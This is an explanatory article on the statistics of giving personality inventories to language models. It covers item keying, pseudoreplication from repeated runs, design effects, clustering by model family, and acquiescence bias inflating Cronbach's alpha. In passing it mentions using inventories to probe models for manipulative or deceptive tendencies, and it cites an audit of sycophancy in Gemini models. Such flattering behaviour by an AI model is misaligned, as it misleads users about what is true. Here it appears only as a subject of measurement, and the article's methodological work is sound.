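# Psychometric validity of personality inventories given to small samples of language models

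## How a personality inventory is given to a language model and scored

A personality inventory is a questionnaire made up of short statements about oneself, called items. The respondent rates each item on a fixed scale, usually from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and the ratings add up to a score for each trait. Psychologists wrote these inventories for people, but researchers now also give them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Researchers often interpret a model's scores as they would a person's, for example by describing the model as agreeable or a little neurotic.

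The statistics used to interpret inventory scores were developed with samples of hundreds or thousands of people. Studies of language models usually use a few dozen models, or one model answering the same questions many times, and researchers disagree about how much of the interpretation used for people still applies.

Most of the work uses the Big Five, which describes personality along five dimensions: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (roughly, proneness to worry and distress). According to *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026), psychologists in 1936 listed some 18,000 trait terms from the English dictionary, and half a century of statistical work reduced the list to five dimensions. Studies across languages support a rival scheme with six dimensions, HEXACO. Two Big Five questionnaires are common in research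 on models, the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI) and the 300-item IPIP-NEO. Some researchers also measure other traits. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) adds Russian-language inventories of anxiety, depression, hostility and the "dark" traits, such as narcissism.

Researchers give personality inventories to language models partly to compare systems, since developers deliberately shape how a model comes across and users form expectations of it. Another reason is safety. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* uses the inventories to look for manipulative or deceptive tendencies, among other things, and Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) argue in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* that safety work has concentrated on specific harms and neglected more basic patterns of behaviour. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) note in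 *Personality Without Persons?*, a paper critical of the practice, that the scores also inform claims about how to govern models.

Another hope is that models can stand in for human participants. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave models the Big Five answers of 816 real people and had the models role-play those people on nine other questionnaires. The correlations between questionnaires were close to the human pattern. This is evidence of how well a model can imitate people, not of what the model is like when it hasn't been told whom to imitate.

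### Scoring four items by hand

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) gives "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" as examples of items about neuroticism. Agreeing with the first indicates more neuroticism, so it is forward-keyed. Agreeing with the second indicates less, so it is reverse-keyed, and the scorer has to flip the answer before adding it to the total. On a five-point scale, the scorer does this by subtracting the answer from 6.

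| Item | Keying | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| I worry about things | forward | 4 | 4 |
| I get stressed out easily | forward | 3 | 3 |
| I keep my cool | reverse | 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| I am relaxed most of the time | reverse | 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 |

The total is 15 on a range from 4 to 20, or 3.75 per item, which is somewhat above the midpoint of 3.

Reverse-keyed items guard against response bias, the tendency to favor one end of the scale whatever the item says. A respondent who answers 4 to all four items above scores 4 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 12, an average of exactly 3, so the bias cancels out. If all four items were forward-keyed, the same respondent would score 16, an average of 4, and would look neurotic. This is a concern with language models, which often agree both that they are introverted and that they are extraverted, according to *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large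 Language Models* (2023). Inventories differ considerably in how well they guard against response bias. The neuroticism scale of the IPIP-NEO has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items, while other questionnaires have very few reverse-keyed items or none.

### What psychologists infer from the scores

Adding up ratings is easy, but it is harder to justify the claim that the total measures something. Psychologists have their own vocabulary for discussing this. For example, a thousand adults might answer the four neuroticism items and four more about extraversion.

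Neuroticism is a latent trait, a lasting tendency that psychologists cannot observe directly but assume in order to explain why adults who agree with "I worry about things" tend to disagree with "I keep my cool". *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) collects six marks of a trait from the psychological literature: it is internal to the person, stable over time, consistent across situations, different from one individual to the next, a cause of behaviour, and an apt summary of that behaviour. It concludes that language models fully meet none of the six, but this is a short position paper that relies on other people's experiments, and those experiments conflict on several of the marks.

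A factor is the statistical counterpart of a latent trait, an unobserved variable that the analyst infers from items whose answers vary together. An item's loading is the strength of its relation to the factor. For example, "I worry about things" might have a loading of .7 on a neuroticism factor and "I keep my cool" a loading of −.6. If the factor is the only thing connecting the two items, their correlation should be the product of the loadings, −.42. In factor analysis, the analyst works backwards from the correlations among all the items, looking for a small number of factors, with loadings, that would reproduce them.

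Factor analysis can be exploratory or confirmatory. In exploratory factor analysis (EFA), the analyst uses the data to estimate how many factors there are and which items belong to each. With our thousand adults, we would hope to find two factors, one per trait. In confirmatory factor analysis (CFA), the analyst specifies the structure beforehand, with four items on one factor, the other four on the second, and none on both, then tests how closely it reproduces the observed correlations.

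A reliable inventory gives consistent scores. Adults who score high in March tend to score high again in April, and a person's answer to one of the four neuroticism items is a fair guide to their answers to the other three. The second property is called internal consistency. Researchers usually report it as Cronbach's alpha, a coefficient that rises with the number of items and with their average correlation.

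Validity is whether a score measures what it is supposed to measure. Adults' shoe sizes barely change from one month to the next, so a "neuroticism" score based on shoe size would be highly reliable but would not measure neuroticism. Serapio-García and colleagues divide the evidence for validity in the standard way. Convergent validity means that the score agrees with other measures of the same trait, such as a second neuroticism inventory. Discriminant validity means that it is largely unrelated to measures of different traits. Criterion validity means that it correlates with outcomes theoretically linked to the trait, such as the number of anxious days people record in a diary.

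A personality inventory has measurement invariance across two groups when its items relate to the trait in the same way in both. Only then can the groups' scores be compared. Suppose a second group of a thousand adults answers in another language, and the translation turns "I keep my cool" into a statement about body temperature. Two equally anxious people, one from each group, will answer that item differently, so part of any gap between the group averages will come from the translation.

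There is reason to doubt comparisons between humans and language models even before anyone collects data. Zierahn and colleagues point to the items "I am the life of the party" and "I leave my belongings around". A model has no belongings, but it can still answer with a number from 1 to 5, and that number can be used to calculate a score.

### Administering the items to a model

To give a personality inventory to a language model, the researcher chooses what goes into the prompt, the text to which the model responds. *The Narcissus Hypothesis* (2025) reproduces a simple prompt that introduces a characteristic that "may or may not apply to you", explains the five points of the scale, instructs the model to reply only with a number from 1 to 5, and then gives the statement.

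The researcher must also choose between asking each item in a fresh conversation (isolated-item administration) and keeping the whole inventory in one. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, opened a new conversation for every item, and Meyer and colleagues did the same with the IPIP-NEO. This prevents one answer from influencing another. In a shared conversation, later answers may depend on earlier ones, so consistent answers could come from the model matching its own earlier text. However, a shared conversation is closer to how a person fills in a form. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) describes a sequential procedure in which each model gets one instruction prompt and then the items in their original order.

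A model may leave items unanswered when the whole inventory is sent in a single request. In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) submitted 120 items at once. A DeepSeek model returned only about 50 answers and ChatGPT returned at most 101, so the researchers split the questionnaire into six groups of 20.

Next comes the question of what counts as the answer. Internally, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment, including the digits 1 to 5. Say that for one item the probabilities of those digits are 0, .1, .2, .6 and .1. There are several ways to turn this into data:

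- Always take the most probable option. The answer is 4, and it will be 4 every time.
- Draw an answer at random according to the probabilities, which is how chatbots normally generate text. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The answer will usually be 4, sometimes 3, now and then 2 or 5.
- Skip the drawing and compute the probability-weighted average: 2 × .1 + 3 × .2 + 4 × .6 + 5 × .1 = 3.7.

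The mean of repeated draws approaches the weighted average. In this example, the mean of thirty draws would fall within about 0.3 of it 95% of the time. Contreras gave every item to every model 30 times and averaged the answers. For the seven models that expose their probabilities, those averages correlated at .999 with the weighted scores. The choice between sampling and weighting therefore matters little for an average over many runs, but it matters more for how spread out the data look. Meyer and colleagues set the temperature to zero to remove the randomness, which leaves essentially one answer per model and item, no matter how often the researcher repeats the item. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a systematic review, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) recommend considering both zero and nonzero temperatures, because a fixed answer is reproducible but may hide part of a model's range.

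Finally, the prompt can be neutral, or it can be a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a described person. One example from Serapio-García and colleagues describes someone who works in an animal shelter, has never met their father and likes mushroom ravioli, and asks how accurately "I value cooperation over competition" describes "you". They combined 50 such descriptions with varied instructions and response scales to get 1,250 versions of the prompt for each model, and scored the answers by ranking the probabilities of the response options. The personas are meant to create variation, because reliability coefficients and factor analyses depend on differences between respondents, and a single model given a single neutral prompt produces few.

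### What goes in the rows

Whatever the procedure, the answers end up in a table. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* describes a typical log, in which each answer carries a label for the model, the language, the questionnaire, the item and the run, a run being one complete repetition of the same items under the same settings. Rearranged with one column per item, invented data for two models and the four neuroticism items might look like this:

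| Model | Run | Worry | Stressed | Cool | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

When people take a personality inventory, researchers can take for granted that each row of data is one person. With language models, the researcher has to decide what counts as a respondent, and therefore whether the table contains four respondents or two.

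One option is to count each model as a respondent. Meyer and colleagues do this because they think a deployed model's default behaviour matters most for its use, though they grant that what makes a "model individual" remains an open question. They also count different sizes of the same model line as separate respondents, because each is trained separately.

Researchers can also treat each run as a row. If one model answers the inventory 500 times, the data has 500 rows, which differ only because the answers are sampled randomly.

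The remaining option is to fill the table with personas, all played by one model. Serapio-García and colleagues obtained their 1,250 response profiles per model this way, and in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, models also answered a later edition of the BFI under many personas. Ye and colleagues describe this as treating the model as a population, in contrast to work that treats it as an individual and tests whether its answers stay consistent.

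The number of rows in the data table depends on whether the researcher averages over runs. Contreras ran 25 models 30 times each, which gives 750 rows if every run has its own row, or 25 if each model's runs are averaged first.

Twenty-five models is not an unusually small sample for this field. AI Productivity's *50 LLMs Took 45 Psychology Tests. The Results Aren't Personality* describes a panel of 50 models, and Meyer and colleagues tested 56. The largest of these recent panels, in Zierahn and colleagues' *Personality Without Persons?*, has 244 models from 49 families of related systems. Meyer and colleagues call their sample large by current standards but still small for studying individual differences. They compare it with a human sample of 20,993 people for the same 300 items.

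## Why repeated answers from one model are not separate respondents

Contreras ran 25 models 30 times each, and the results can be analyzed as 750 rows, one per run, or as 25 rows, one per model. The average scores are the same either way, but the choice affects how precise those averages appear and how strong the correlations between items seem, and those correlations are the only input to a factor analysis.

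When a model answers the item "I worry about things" in a fresh conversation, it draws a digit from a fixed set of probabilities, and every further run is another draw from the same set. More runs therefore give a more precise estimate of that model's probabilities but no information about other models. Even the gain in precision is soon very small. Contreras's 30-run averages matched the probability-weighted scores almost perfectly (r = .999), so further runs would have added very little.

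In *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, Milička (2024) also argues that repeating a prompt does not produce independent trials, even at a high temperature, because each repetition samples from the same distribution. This applies to generated text of any kind. Counting the repetitions as separate cases is a mistake that scientists in other fields call pseudoreplication. A glossary entry by Farrar, Cockcroft and colleagues gives the example of counting several data points from one participant, or from one crop, as separate samples.

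### When a run can count as an observation

Repeated answers from one model are useful data when the question is about that model. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, distinguishes the unit of observation (a single answer) from the experimental unit (the smallest thing the researcher samples or manipulates independently) and the unit of analysis (the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion). If a researcher wants to know whether model A's neuroticism score is above 3, each run can serve as an experimental unit, and Lin suggests adding runs until the 95% confidence interval for the mean has narrowed to, say, 0.2 points on either side. But if the question is whether neuroticism and extraversion are correlated across language models, the experimental unit is the model, so all of model A's runs together count as one unit.

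Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, argues that answers from fresh conversations may be conditionally independent without being independent in the way that different people's answers are. Conditional independence means that two things are unrelated once a third is known. If a researcher already knows model A's probabilities for "I worry about things", seeing it answer 2 in one run doesn't help predict its answer in the next. But if the researcher doesn't know which of 25 models is answering, a 2 in the first run suggests a model that tends to answer low, which makes 2 a good guess for the second run too. Repeated answers from the same model are therefore correlated in a table that mixes several models.

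Standard significance tests and confidence intervals assume that the rows are independent, not just independent given the model. Lin gives the example of a study that treats 1,000 completions from one model at temperature 1.0 as 1,000 participants, and so reports confidence intervals that are too narrow. Answers from the same conversation may not be independent even given the model, because later answers may depend on earlier ones.

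### The design effect

The value of the extra runs can be calculated. Let σ² be the variance of a single answer from a randomly chosen model. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of that variance that lies between models rather than between runs of the same model. It is also the correlation between two answers from the same model, so their covariance is ICC × σ².

The sum of k answers from one model has a variance made up of k separate variances and k(k − 1) covariances:

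kσ² + k(k − 1) × ICC × σ²

Dividing by k² gives the variance of their mean:

(σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1) × ICC]

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) uses this expression to calculate how many human ratings are needed to compare chatbots. If the k answers were independent, the variance of their mean would be σ²/k. The part in square brackets, called the design effect, is the factor by which correlation between the answers multiplies that variance. Averaging over several independent models divides the variance by the number of models but does not change the design effect. Dividing the actual number of rows by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent rows that would give the same precision.

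Contreras explored the factor structure with 15 of the 30 runs, which makes 375 rows. With an ICC of .9, the design effect is 1 + 14 × .9 = 13.6, and the 375 rows are worth about 28 independent ones. With an ICC of .5, the design effect is 8, and they are worth about 47. Other numbers of runs give the following results for 25 models:

| Runs per model | Rows | Worth at ICC .9 | Worth at ICC .5 |
|---|---|---|---|
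| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 5 | 125 | 27.2 | 41.7 |
| 15 | 375 | 27.6 | 46.9 |
| 30 | 750 | 27.7 | 48.4 |
| no limit | no limit | 27.8 | 50 |

As the number of runs per model (k) grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of models divided by the ICC. At an ICC of .9, the limit for 25 models is about 28, so no number of runs will make them as informative as 30 independent rows.

Noisier answers, those with an ICC of .5, give a larger effective sample size because it is counted in rows, and each row is one run of one model. When answers are noisy, a single run is a poor measurement, so it takes more rows to match 25 well-measured models. The average is still slightly less precise. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 1 and each of the 25 models is run 15 times, the standard error of the average is .201 at an ICC of .9 and .207 at an ICC of .5. Unlimited runs would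 reduce both to .200, and only adding models would reduce them further. A researcher can therefore increase the effective sample size by raising the temperature, even though this makes the average less precise.

Both ICCs in the table are realistic for repeated answers. In an experiment reported in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models judged each item ten times. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt, the ICC was between .50 and .93, which made ten ratings equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The clusters in that experiment are items rather than models, but the arithmetic is the same. The ICC had no apparent relation to a model's size or family.

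At temperature zero, the ICC is close to 1 and repetition adds almost nothing. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, ran each of its 225 short scenarios 30 times and reduced the results to one proportion per scenario. Treating the runs as independent would have raised the sample to 6,750 and made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small, since the formula gives a factor of √30 when the ICC is 1.

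### 225,000 decisions by GPT-3.5

A case from medical informatics shows how much treating repeated answers as independent can change a conclusion. The original researchers tested whether GPT-3.5, acting as a peer reviewer, favoured authors from prestigious universities. They paired each of 30 medical abstracts with 30 universities suggested by ChatGPT, ten from each of three tiers of prestige, and asked the model 250 times whether to accept each of the 900 combinations. It accepted 38.4% of abstracts with a top-tier affiliation, 37.5% with a middle-tier one and 36.7% with a low-tier one. A test that treated the 225,000 decisions as independent found these small differences highly significant.

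Gallo, Baiocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing best practices in large language model research*, reanalysed the decisions with a mixed-effects logistic regression. This regression gives each abstract and university its own random shift in the odds of acceptance, which allows decisions about the same text to resemble each other. The odds ratios below compare each tier with the middle one, and a value of 1 means no difference.

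| Tier | Treating decisions as independent | Allowing for correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1.04 (95% CI 1.02 to 1.06), p < .001 | 1.07 (0.95 to 1.22), p = .27 |
| Low | 0.97 (0.95 to 0.99), p = .002 | 0.94 (0.83 to 1.07), p = .36 |

The estimates hardly changed, but the interval for the top tier became more than six times as wide, and neither difference remained significant. The ICC was .69, which makes 250 repetitions of a prompt equivalent to 1.45 independent answers. Ten repetitions would have been equivalent to 1.39, so the other 240 added only about 0.06. Changing the wording may not help much either, since Gallo and colleagues found an ICC of .73 in a second dataset, where the prompts varied between five strategies for diagnostic reasoning.

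Not everybody accepts the correction. In a reply cited by Gallo and colleagues, the original researchers suggested that repeated answers might count as independent because the model is so complex and its output partly random. This argument is reasonable if the question is only about those 900 texts. With 75,000 decisions per tier, the acceptance rates are accurate to within about a third of a percentage point, so the gap between top and low tiers is probably real for those abstracts and universities. But a claim of bias towards prestigious universities also covers other abstracts and universities, and the researchers had only 30 of each.

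The reanalysis's non-significant result is only weak evidence that GPT-3.5 is unbiased. Gallo and colleagues calculate that, once they allow for the correlation, the chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points falls from 100% to 33%. They say the original study should have used more abstracts.

Other findings hold up after the same correction. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Google's Gemini models, uses 8,830 responses to 350 recurring prompts. These carry about as much information as 1,716 independent responses, so the published confidence intervals are roughly 2.3 times too narrow. But the difference between three generations of Gemini was large enough that a test comparing them prompt by prompt still found overwhelming evidence for it.

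### What pooled runs do to correlations between items

The calculations so far have concerned averages, but factor analysis requires correlations between items. For estimating those correlations, pooling the runs is no better than averaging each model's runs first.

In a table with one row per run, the covariance of any two items splits exactly into two parts:

total covariance = covariance of the models' average answers + average covariance across runs of the same model

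The between-model part is positive if models that give higher ratings to "I worry about things" also give higher ratings to "I get stressed out easily". Researchers look for this pattern when they ask whether language models have a neuroticism factor. The within-model part is positive if a single model tends to give higher ratings to both items in the same runs.

Under isolated-item administration there can be no such tendency. Model A's answer to "I worry about things" in run 7 comes from one conversation and its answer to "I get stressed out easily" in run 7 comes from another. The only link between them is the number 7, which the researcher assigned. Here are two ways of writing down the same four conversations, with invented answers:

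| | Worry | Stressed | Stressed, with the run numbers swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Run 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The two items rise together in the original order, but after the swap one rises as the other falls. Neither order is more correct, because nothing links the conversations. Averaged over all possible pairings, the covariance between the items is exactly zero.

Run-to-run variation does not cancel out of the item variances, so it increases the denominator of every correlation. In the pooled table, the expected correlation between two items is the correlation between the models' true average answers multiplied by the square root of the product of the items' ICCs. If the true averages correlate at .8 and both items have an ICC of .9, the pooled correlation is .72. With ICCs of .5, it is .40. Factor loadings also shrink. A loading of .7 becomes about .5 when every item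 has an ICC of .5.

Averaging each model's runs removes most of this noise. With ICCs of .5 and 15 runs per model, the averages would correlate at .75, close to the true .8. Repeated runs are therefore useful for making the averages more precise, but they cannot add any pattern among the items beyond what the 25 averages already contain.

The extreme case is a single model that answers the inventory 500 times, with every item in a fresh conversation. With only one model and no shared context between items, the expected correlation between any two items is zero. Over 500 runs, chance alone will produce correlations of up to about .09 in either direction, and any factors extracted from them will reflect sampling noise.

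*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports a result that fits this argument, but it is not strong evidence. The study varied only the sampling parameters, such as temperature, and the Big Five scales had a Cronbach's alpha of about zero for GPT-4o Mini. However, that model's answers barely varied, which leaves little to correlate. The other ten models had higher alphas on average, which doesn't contradict the argument because runs at different settings are not draws from the same distribution. A higher temperature, for example, tends to pull a model's average answer towards the middle of the scale on many items at once, so the items will correlate even if no trait connects them.

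Something similar could happen by accident. Contreras collected about 80% of DeepSeek R1's answers through the developer's service and the rest through Microsoft's. If the two services ran the model slightly differently, and whole blocks of run numbers came from one of them, the run number would carry some information, but only about the servers.

When a model answers the items in one conversation, its answers are connected, so the within-model covariance can be nonzero. But that covariance may come from the model matching its earlier text rather than from a trait.

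### Models that share a developer, base model or training data

Averaging the runs gives one row per model, but those rows may not be independent either. Developers release the same model line in several sizes, often with similar training data and methods. Others start from a published base model and train it further. Contreras acknowledges that, for this reason, the 25 models from 17 developers are not independent draws.

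The design effect also applies when the clusters are families of models. Zierahn and colleagues' panel has 244 models in 49 families, or about five per family. As an illustration, if half the variance in scores lay between families (an ICC of .5), the design effect would be 1 + 3.98 × .5, or about 3, and the 244 models would carry about as much information as 80 independent ones. The equivalent number would be about 136 at an ICC of .2 and about 58 at .8. If models from the same provider turn out to score very differently from each other, the lower ICC is closer to the truth.

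This calculation assumes families of equal size. Uneven families reduce the effective sample further, because the largest ones dominate the average. Contreras's panel has four models from OpenAI, three each from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two from DeepSeek and one from each of 13 other developers. With a family ICC of .5, the effective sample is 16 using the actual family sizes, compared with 20 using the average size.

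Model families from different companies can also resemble each other. Milička notes that developers typically train on similar data, such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Newer models also learn from text that older models wrote, partly because developers use it deliberately and partly because they cannot easily filter it out.

No statistical correction fully solves this problem. If all current models answer an item similarly because they have read the same web pages, their agreement looks like a fact about language models in general, and the table doesn't show that a model with other training data would answer differently. Milička concludes that general claims about all language models may need theoretical arguments rather than tests on samples. A claim that some model can do a certain thing is easier to support, since one example is enough. Milička's conclusion about general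 claims is too pessimistic for someone who only wants to describe the models now in use, because eighty effective respondents are still a sample, though a modest one.

### Remedies, and how many models they need

Averaging each model's runs is the obvious remedy. Farrar and colleagues warn that this loses information and statistical power. Lin's workflow paper, however, cites work showing that when every model has the same number of runs, averaging is mathematically equivalent to a multilevel model, a more complicated method that keeps every row. Lin's view seems right for comparing models on an inventory. A design with 30 runs per model meets that condition, and most of the apparent loss of power is not real. Averaging does hide how much each model varies from run to run, so researchers should report that variation separately.

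Contreras instead kept all 375 rows and gave each a weight of 1/15, so that every model counted as one respondent. This gives the correct sample size of 25 in formulas that use it, such as significance tests. But equal weights cancel out of a correlation, so the weighted correlations are identical to the unweighted ones, and run-to-run noise still weakens them. Contreras also repeated the factor analysis on the 25 model averages, which avoids this problem. The factors were nearly the same, as expected from the same 25 models.

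A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly sampling from the data with replacement and rerunning the analysis on each sample. In a cluster bootstrap, the researcher draws whole clusters. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages in a conversation affect language models' judgments, has 8,387 observations on 63 items, which carry about as much information as 870 independent observations. Its confidence interval for the main effect comes from 1,000 resamples of entire items. For an inventory, the researcher would resample models together with all their runs, or better, families together with all their models. The resamples can contain only the clusters already in the data. A resample of 25 models drawn from 25 contains about 16 different models on average, and with five models there are only 126 possible resamples. When there are few clusters, Lin treats the cluster bootstrap as a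 check on other methods, not as the default.

Gallo and colleagues used mixed-effects models, which estimate how much of the variation belongs to each kind of cluster. These can handle unequal numbers of runs and include language models and items at the same time. Lin suggests having at least 20 language models for stable estimates of the variance between them. Estimating the variance between families is harder. In Contreras's panel, only four developers contributed more than one model, so all the evidence about resemblance within families comes from those four.

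Because every model answers the same items, the analysis must also account for the items. *Who Gets Named* (2026) has a similar design, with four models each answering 120 prompts five times. For comparing groups of prompts, the 2,400 answers carry only as much information as 407 independent ones. For comparing models, the repeated prompts are an advantage, because all four models answer the same ones and differences between prompts cancel out. Applying the design effect to that comparison would adjust the uncertainty in the wrong direction. Lin also recommends comparing models item by item on the same questions. With an inventory, a researcher can establish quite precisely that model A scores higher than model B, but the result is not evidence about a third model.

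A common shortcut is to run an ordinary regression on all the rows and then adjust the standard errors for clustering by model. Lin warns that these cluster-robust standard errors can be too small when there are fewer than about 20 clusters (here, models), though the threshold depends on the ICC and on how balanced the clusters are. Lin recommends corrected versions as a check.

Even with 25 models, statistical methods that account for repeated answers from the same model may disagree. Contreras tested whether models' descriptions of themselves predicted 906 ratings by human judges. The relationship was significant for one of the five traits with cluster-robust standard errors (p = .011), but for none with a cluster bootstrap or a mixed-effects model. According to Lin, all such methods become highly unreliable with fewer than five models, and researchers should then describe the models they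 tested without generalizing to others.

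## Internal consistency and the tendency to answer toward one end of the scale

Once each model has one row of averaged answers, researchers can check a scale's internal consistency, usually with Cronbach's alpha. A high alpha is hard to interpret for language models, because items also correlate when the models differ only in how readily they agree with statements.

### Calculating Cronbach's alpha

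Take a scale with k items, and let r̄ be the average correlation between pairs of items after the scorer has flipped the reverse-keyed ones. Then

α = k r̄ / [1 + (k − 1) r̄]

For ten items with an average correlation of .61, alpha is 6.1 / (1 + 9 × .61) = 6.1 / 6.49, or .94. Serapio-García and colleagues call values below .50 unacceptable, values from .80 to .90 good, and values of .90 and above excellent, so this scale would rate as excellent.

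A long scale can reach a high alpha even when its items are very weakly related. A ten-item scale reaches an alpha of .8 when its items correlate at .29 on average, but a sixty-item scale reaches it at only .06.

Alpha also doesn't measure how widely respondents differ. If everyone's answers moved halfway towards the group average, the correlations and alpha would stay the same. This matters when models play survey respondents. According to *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), which had models simulate people's attitudes to retirement, strongly correlated items combined with a narrow range of answers indicate stereotyped characters who lack the variety of real people.

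### Why a high alpha may not indicate a trait

Alpha equals the reliability of the total score only if every item is equally related to the trait and the items have nothing else in common. A response bias affects every item, so it breaks the second condition. The best-known kind in people is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with statements whatever their content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the effect in human surveys is around 10%. Respondents can also lean towards disagreement, or towards the option with a certain label.

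If a group of models had no traits and differed only in how strongly they tended to agree, the models with the strongest tendency would score highest on every one of ten forward-keyed items. The average correlation between items could easily be .61 and alpha .94, just as if the models differed in neuroticism. Serapio-García and colleagues also report Guttman's λ6 and McDonald's ω, but both coefficients depend on the same relations between items, so they can't distinguish a tendency to agree from neuroticism either.

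Reverse-keyed items do help. Among these imaginary models, two items with the same keying correlate at .61. Two items with opposite keying correlate at −.61 after scoring, since the scorer has flipped one of them. Averaging over all 45 pairs of items gives:

| Reverse-keyed items out of ten | Average correlation | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .61 | .94 |
| 1 | .37 | .85 |
| 2 | .18 | .68 |
| 3 | .04 | .30 |
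| 4 | −.04 | −.64 |
| 5 | −.07 | −1.74 |

Every row uses the same models and changes only the questionnaire. If the models differed in neuroticism and had no response bias, alpha would be .94 throughout. One reverse-keyed item gives little protection against response bias, since alpha is still .85. Reliability is a proportion and can't fall below zero, but alpha, which estimates it, is negative when the scored items covary negatively on average.

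Psychologists therefore recommend balanced keying, with half of the items reversed. *Measuring single constructs by single items*, a paper about a very short inventory for people, supports balanced keying but argues that it probably does not remove acquiescence completely. Complete removal would require forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items to attract equal agreement, and acquiescence to work the same way on items that contain a negation.

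Balancing also removes response bias only from the total score. The Japanese version of a later Big Five inventory, the BFI-2, has equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, so an individual's bias cancels out of each scale's total. But *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* reports that an extra factor for acquiescence was still needed to describe the individual items well. Factor analyses of language models' answers also start from individual items, so even a balanced inventory can produce a factor that reflects only response bias.

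### Separating trait from bias

Meyer and colleagues begin with an equation for a single answer:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the respondent's answer to an item and m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a five-point scale). The keying k (a different k from the number of items above) is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The respondent's trait is θ, ε is noise, and b is the response bias, which pushes answers towards the high end of the scale when positive and the low end when negative.

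A respondent with a neuroticism of 4 and a bias of 0.5 would, on average, rate "I worry about things" at 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5 and "I keep my cool" at 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. The trait moves the two answers in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction.

Let F be a respondent's average answer to the forward-keyed items and R the average answer to the reverse-keyed items before any flipping. With enough items the noise averages out, leaving

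F = θ + b
R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the bias, and adding the two lines removes the trait. The estimates are therefore

trait = m + (F − R)/2
bias = (F + R)/2 − m

Three invented respondents show how this works:

| Respondent | F | R | Trait | Bias | Score from forward items | Score from reverse items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds only to content | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
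| Answers 4 to everything | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Mostly biased | 4 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 4 | 2.6 |

On an inventory with only forward-keyed items, all three would get the same neuroticism score of 4. On one with only reverse-keyed items, the second and third would seem calm. A researcher could therefore make the second or third seem either neurotic or calm by choosing which items to include.

For a whole group, Meyer and colleagues look at the correlation between F and R across respondents, which they call ρ. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high F will have a low R and ρ will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, ρ will be positive. Assuming that trait and bias are unrelated, F and R each have a variance equal to the trait variance plus the bias variance, and their covariance is the bias variance minus the trait variance. So

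ρ = (bias variance − trait variance) / (bias variance + trait variance)

Rearranging gives the share of the systematic variation that comes from bias:

bias share = (1 + ρ)/2

For neuroticism, ρ was +.68 among language models, which gives a bias share of (1 + .68)/2 = .84. Among people, ρ was −.82, which gives a bias share of (1 − .82)/2 = .09.

### Results from 56 models and 29 instruments

Meyer and colleagues tested 46 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and ten proprietary ones, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. The open-weight models ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. All 56 models answered the IPIP-NEO and a battery of questionnaires and gambling tasks about risk, a total of 29 instruments if every scale is counted separately. In addition to the large human sample for the IPIP-NEO, the researchers used existing data from 1,507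 people for the risk battery.

On each of the Big Five, response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people. Five models gave the same number for every item of the IPIP-NEO. Without them, ρ fell to between +.55 and +.74, which still corresponds to a bias share of about 78–87%.

The 29 instruments range from completely forward-keyed to evenly balanced. Among language models, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −.95 with the average correlation between items. Instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items had an average correlation between items of .61 and alphas between .85 and .96. On balanced instruments the average correlation was close to zero, and alpha was sometimes negative, reaching −.52 on one behavioural task. This roughly matches the table of imaginary models, although the lowest alpha in that table is much lower. In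 people, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at only −.41 with the average correlation between items, and balanced scales were still internally consistent.

The correlation of −.95 is across instruments that differ in much besides keying. The 29 instruments also come from only 13 questionnaires and tasks, so they are not fully independent. But even with 13 independent data points, the 95% confidence interval would be about −.99 to −.84. The bias shares are stronger evidence on this point, because Meyer and colleagues compared forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items within the same scale.

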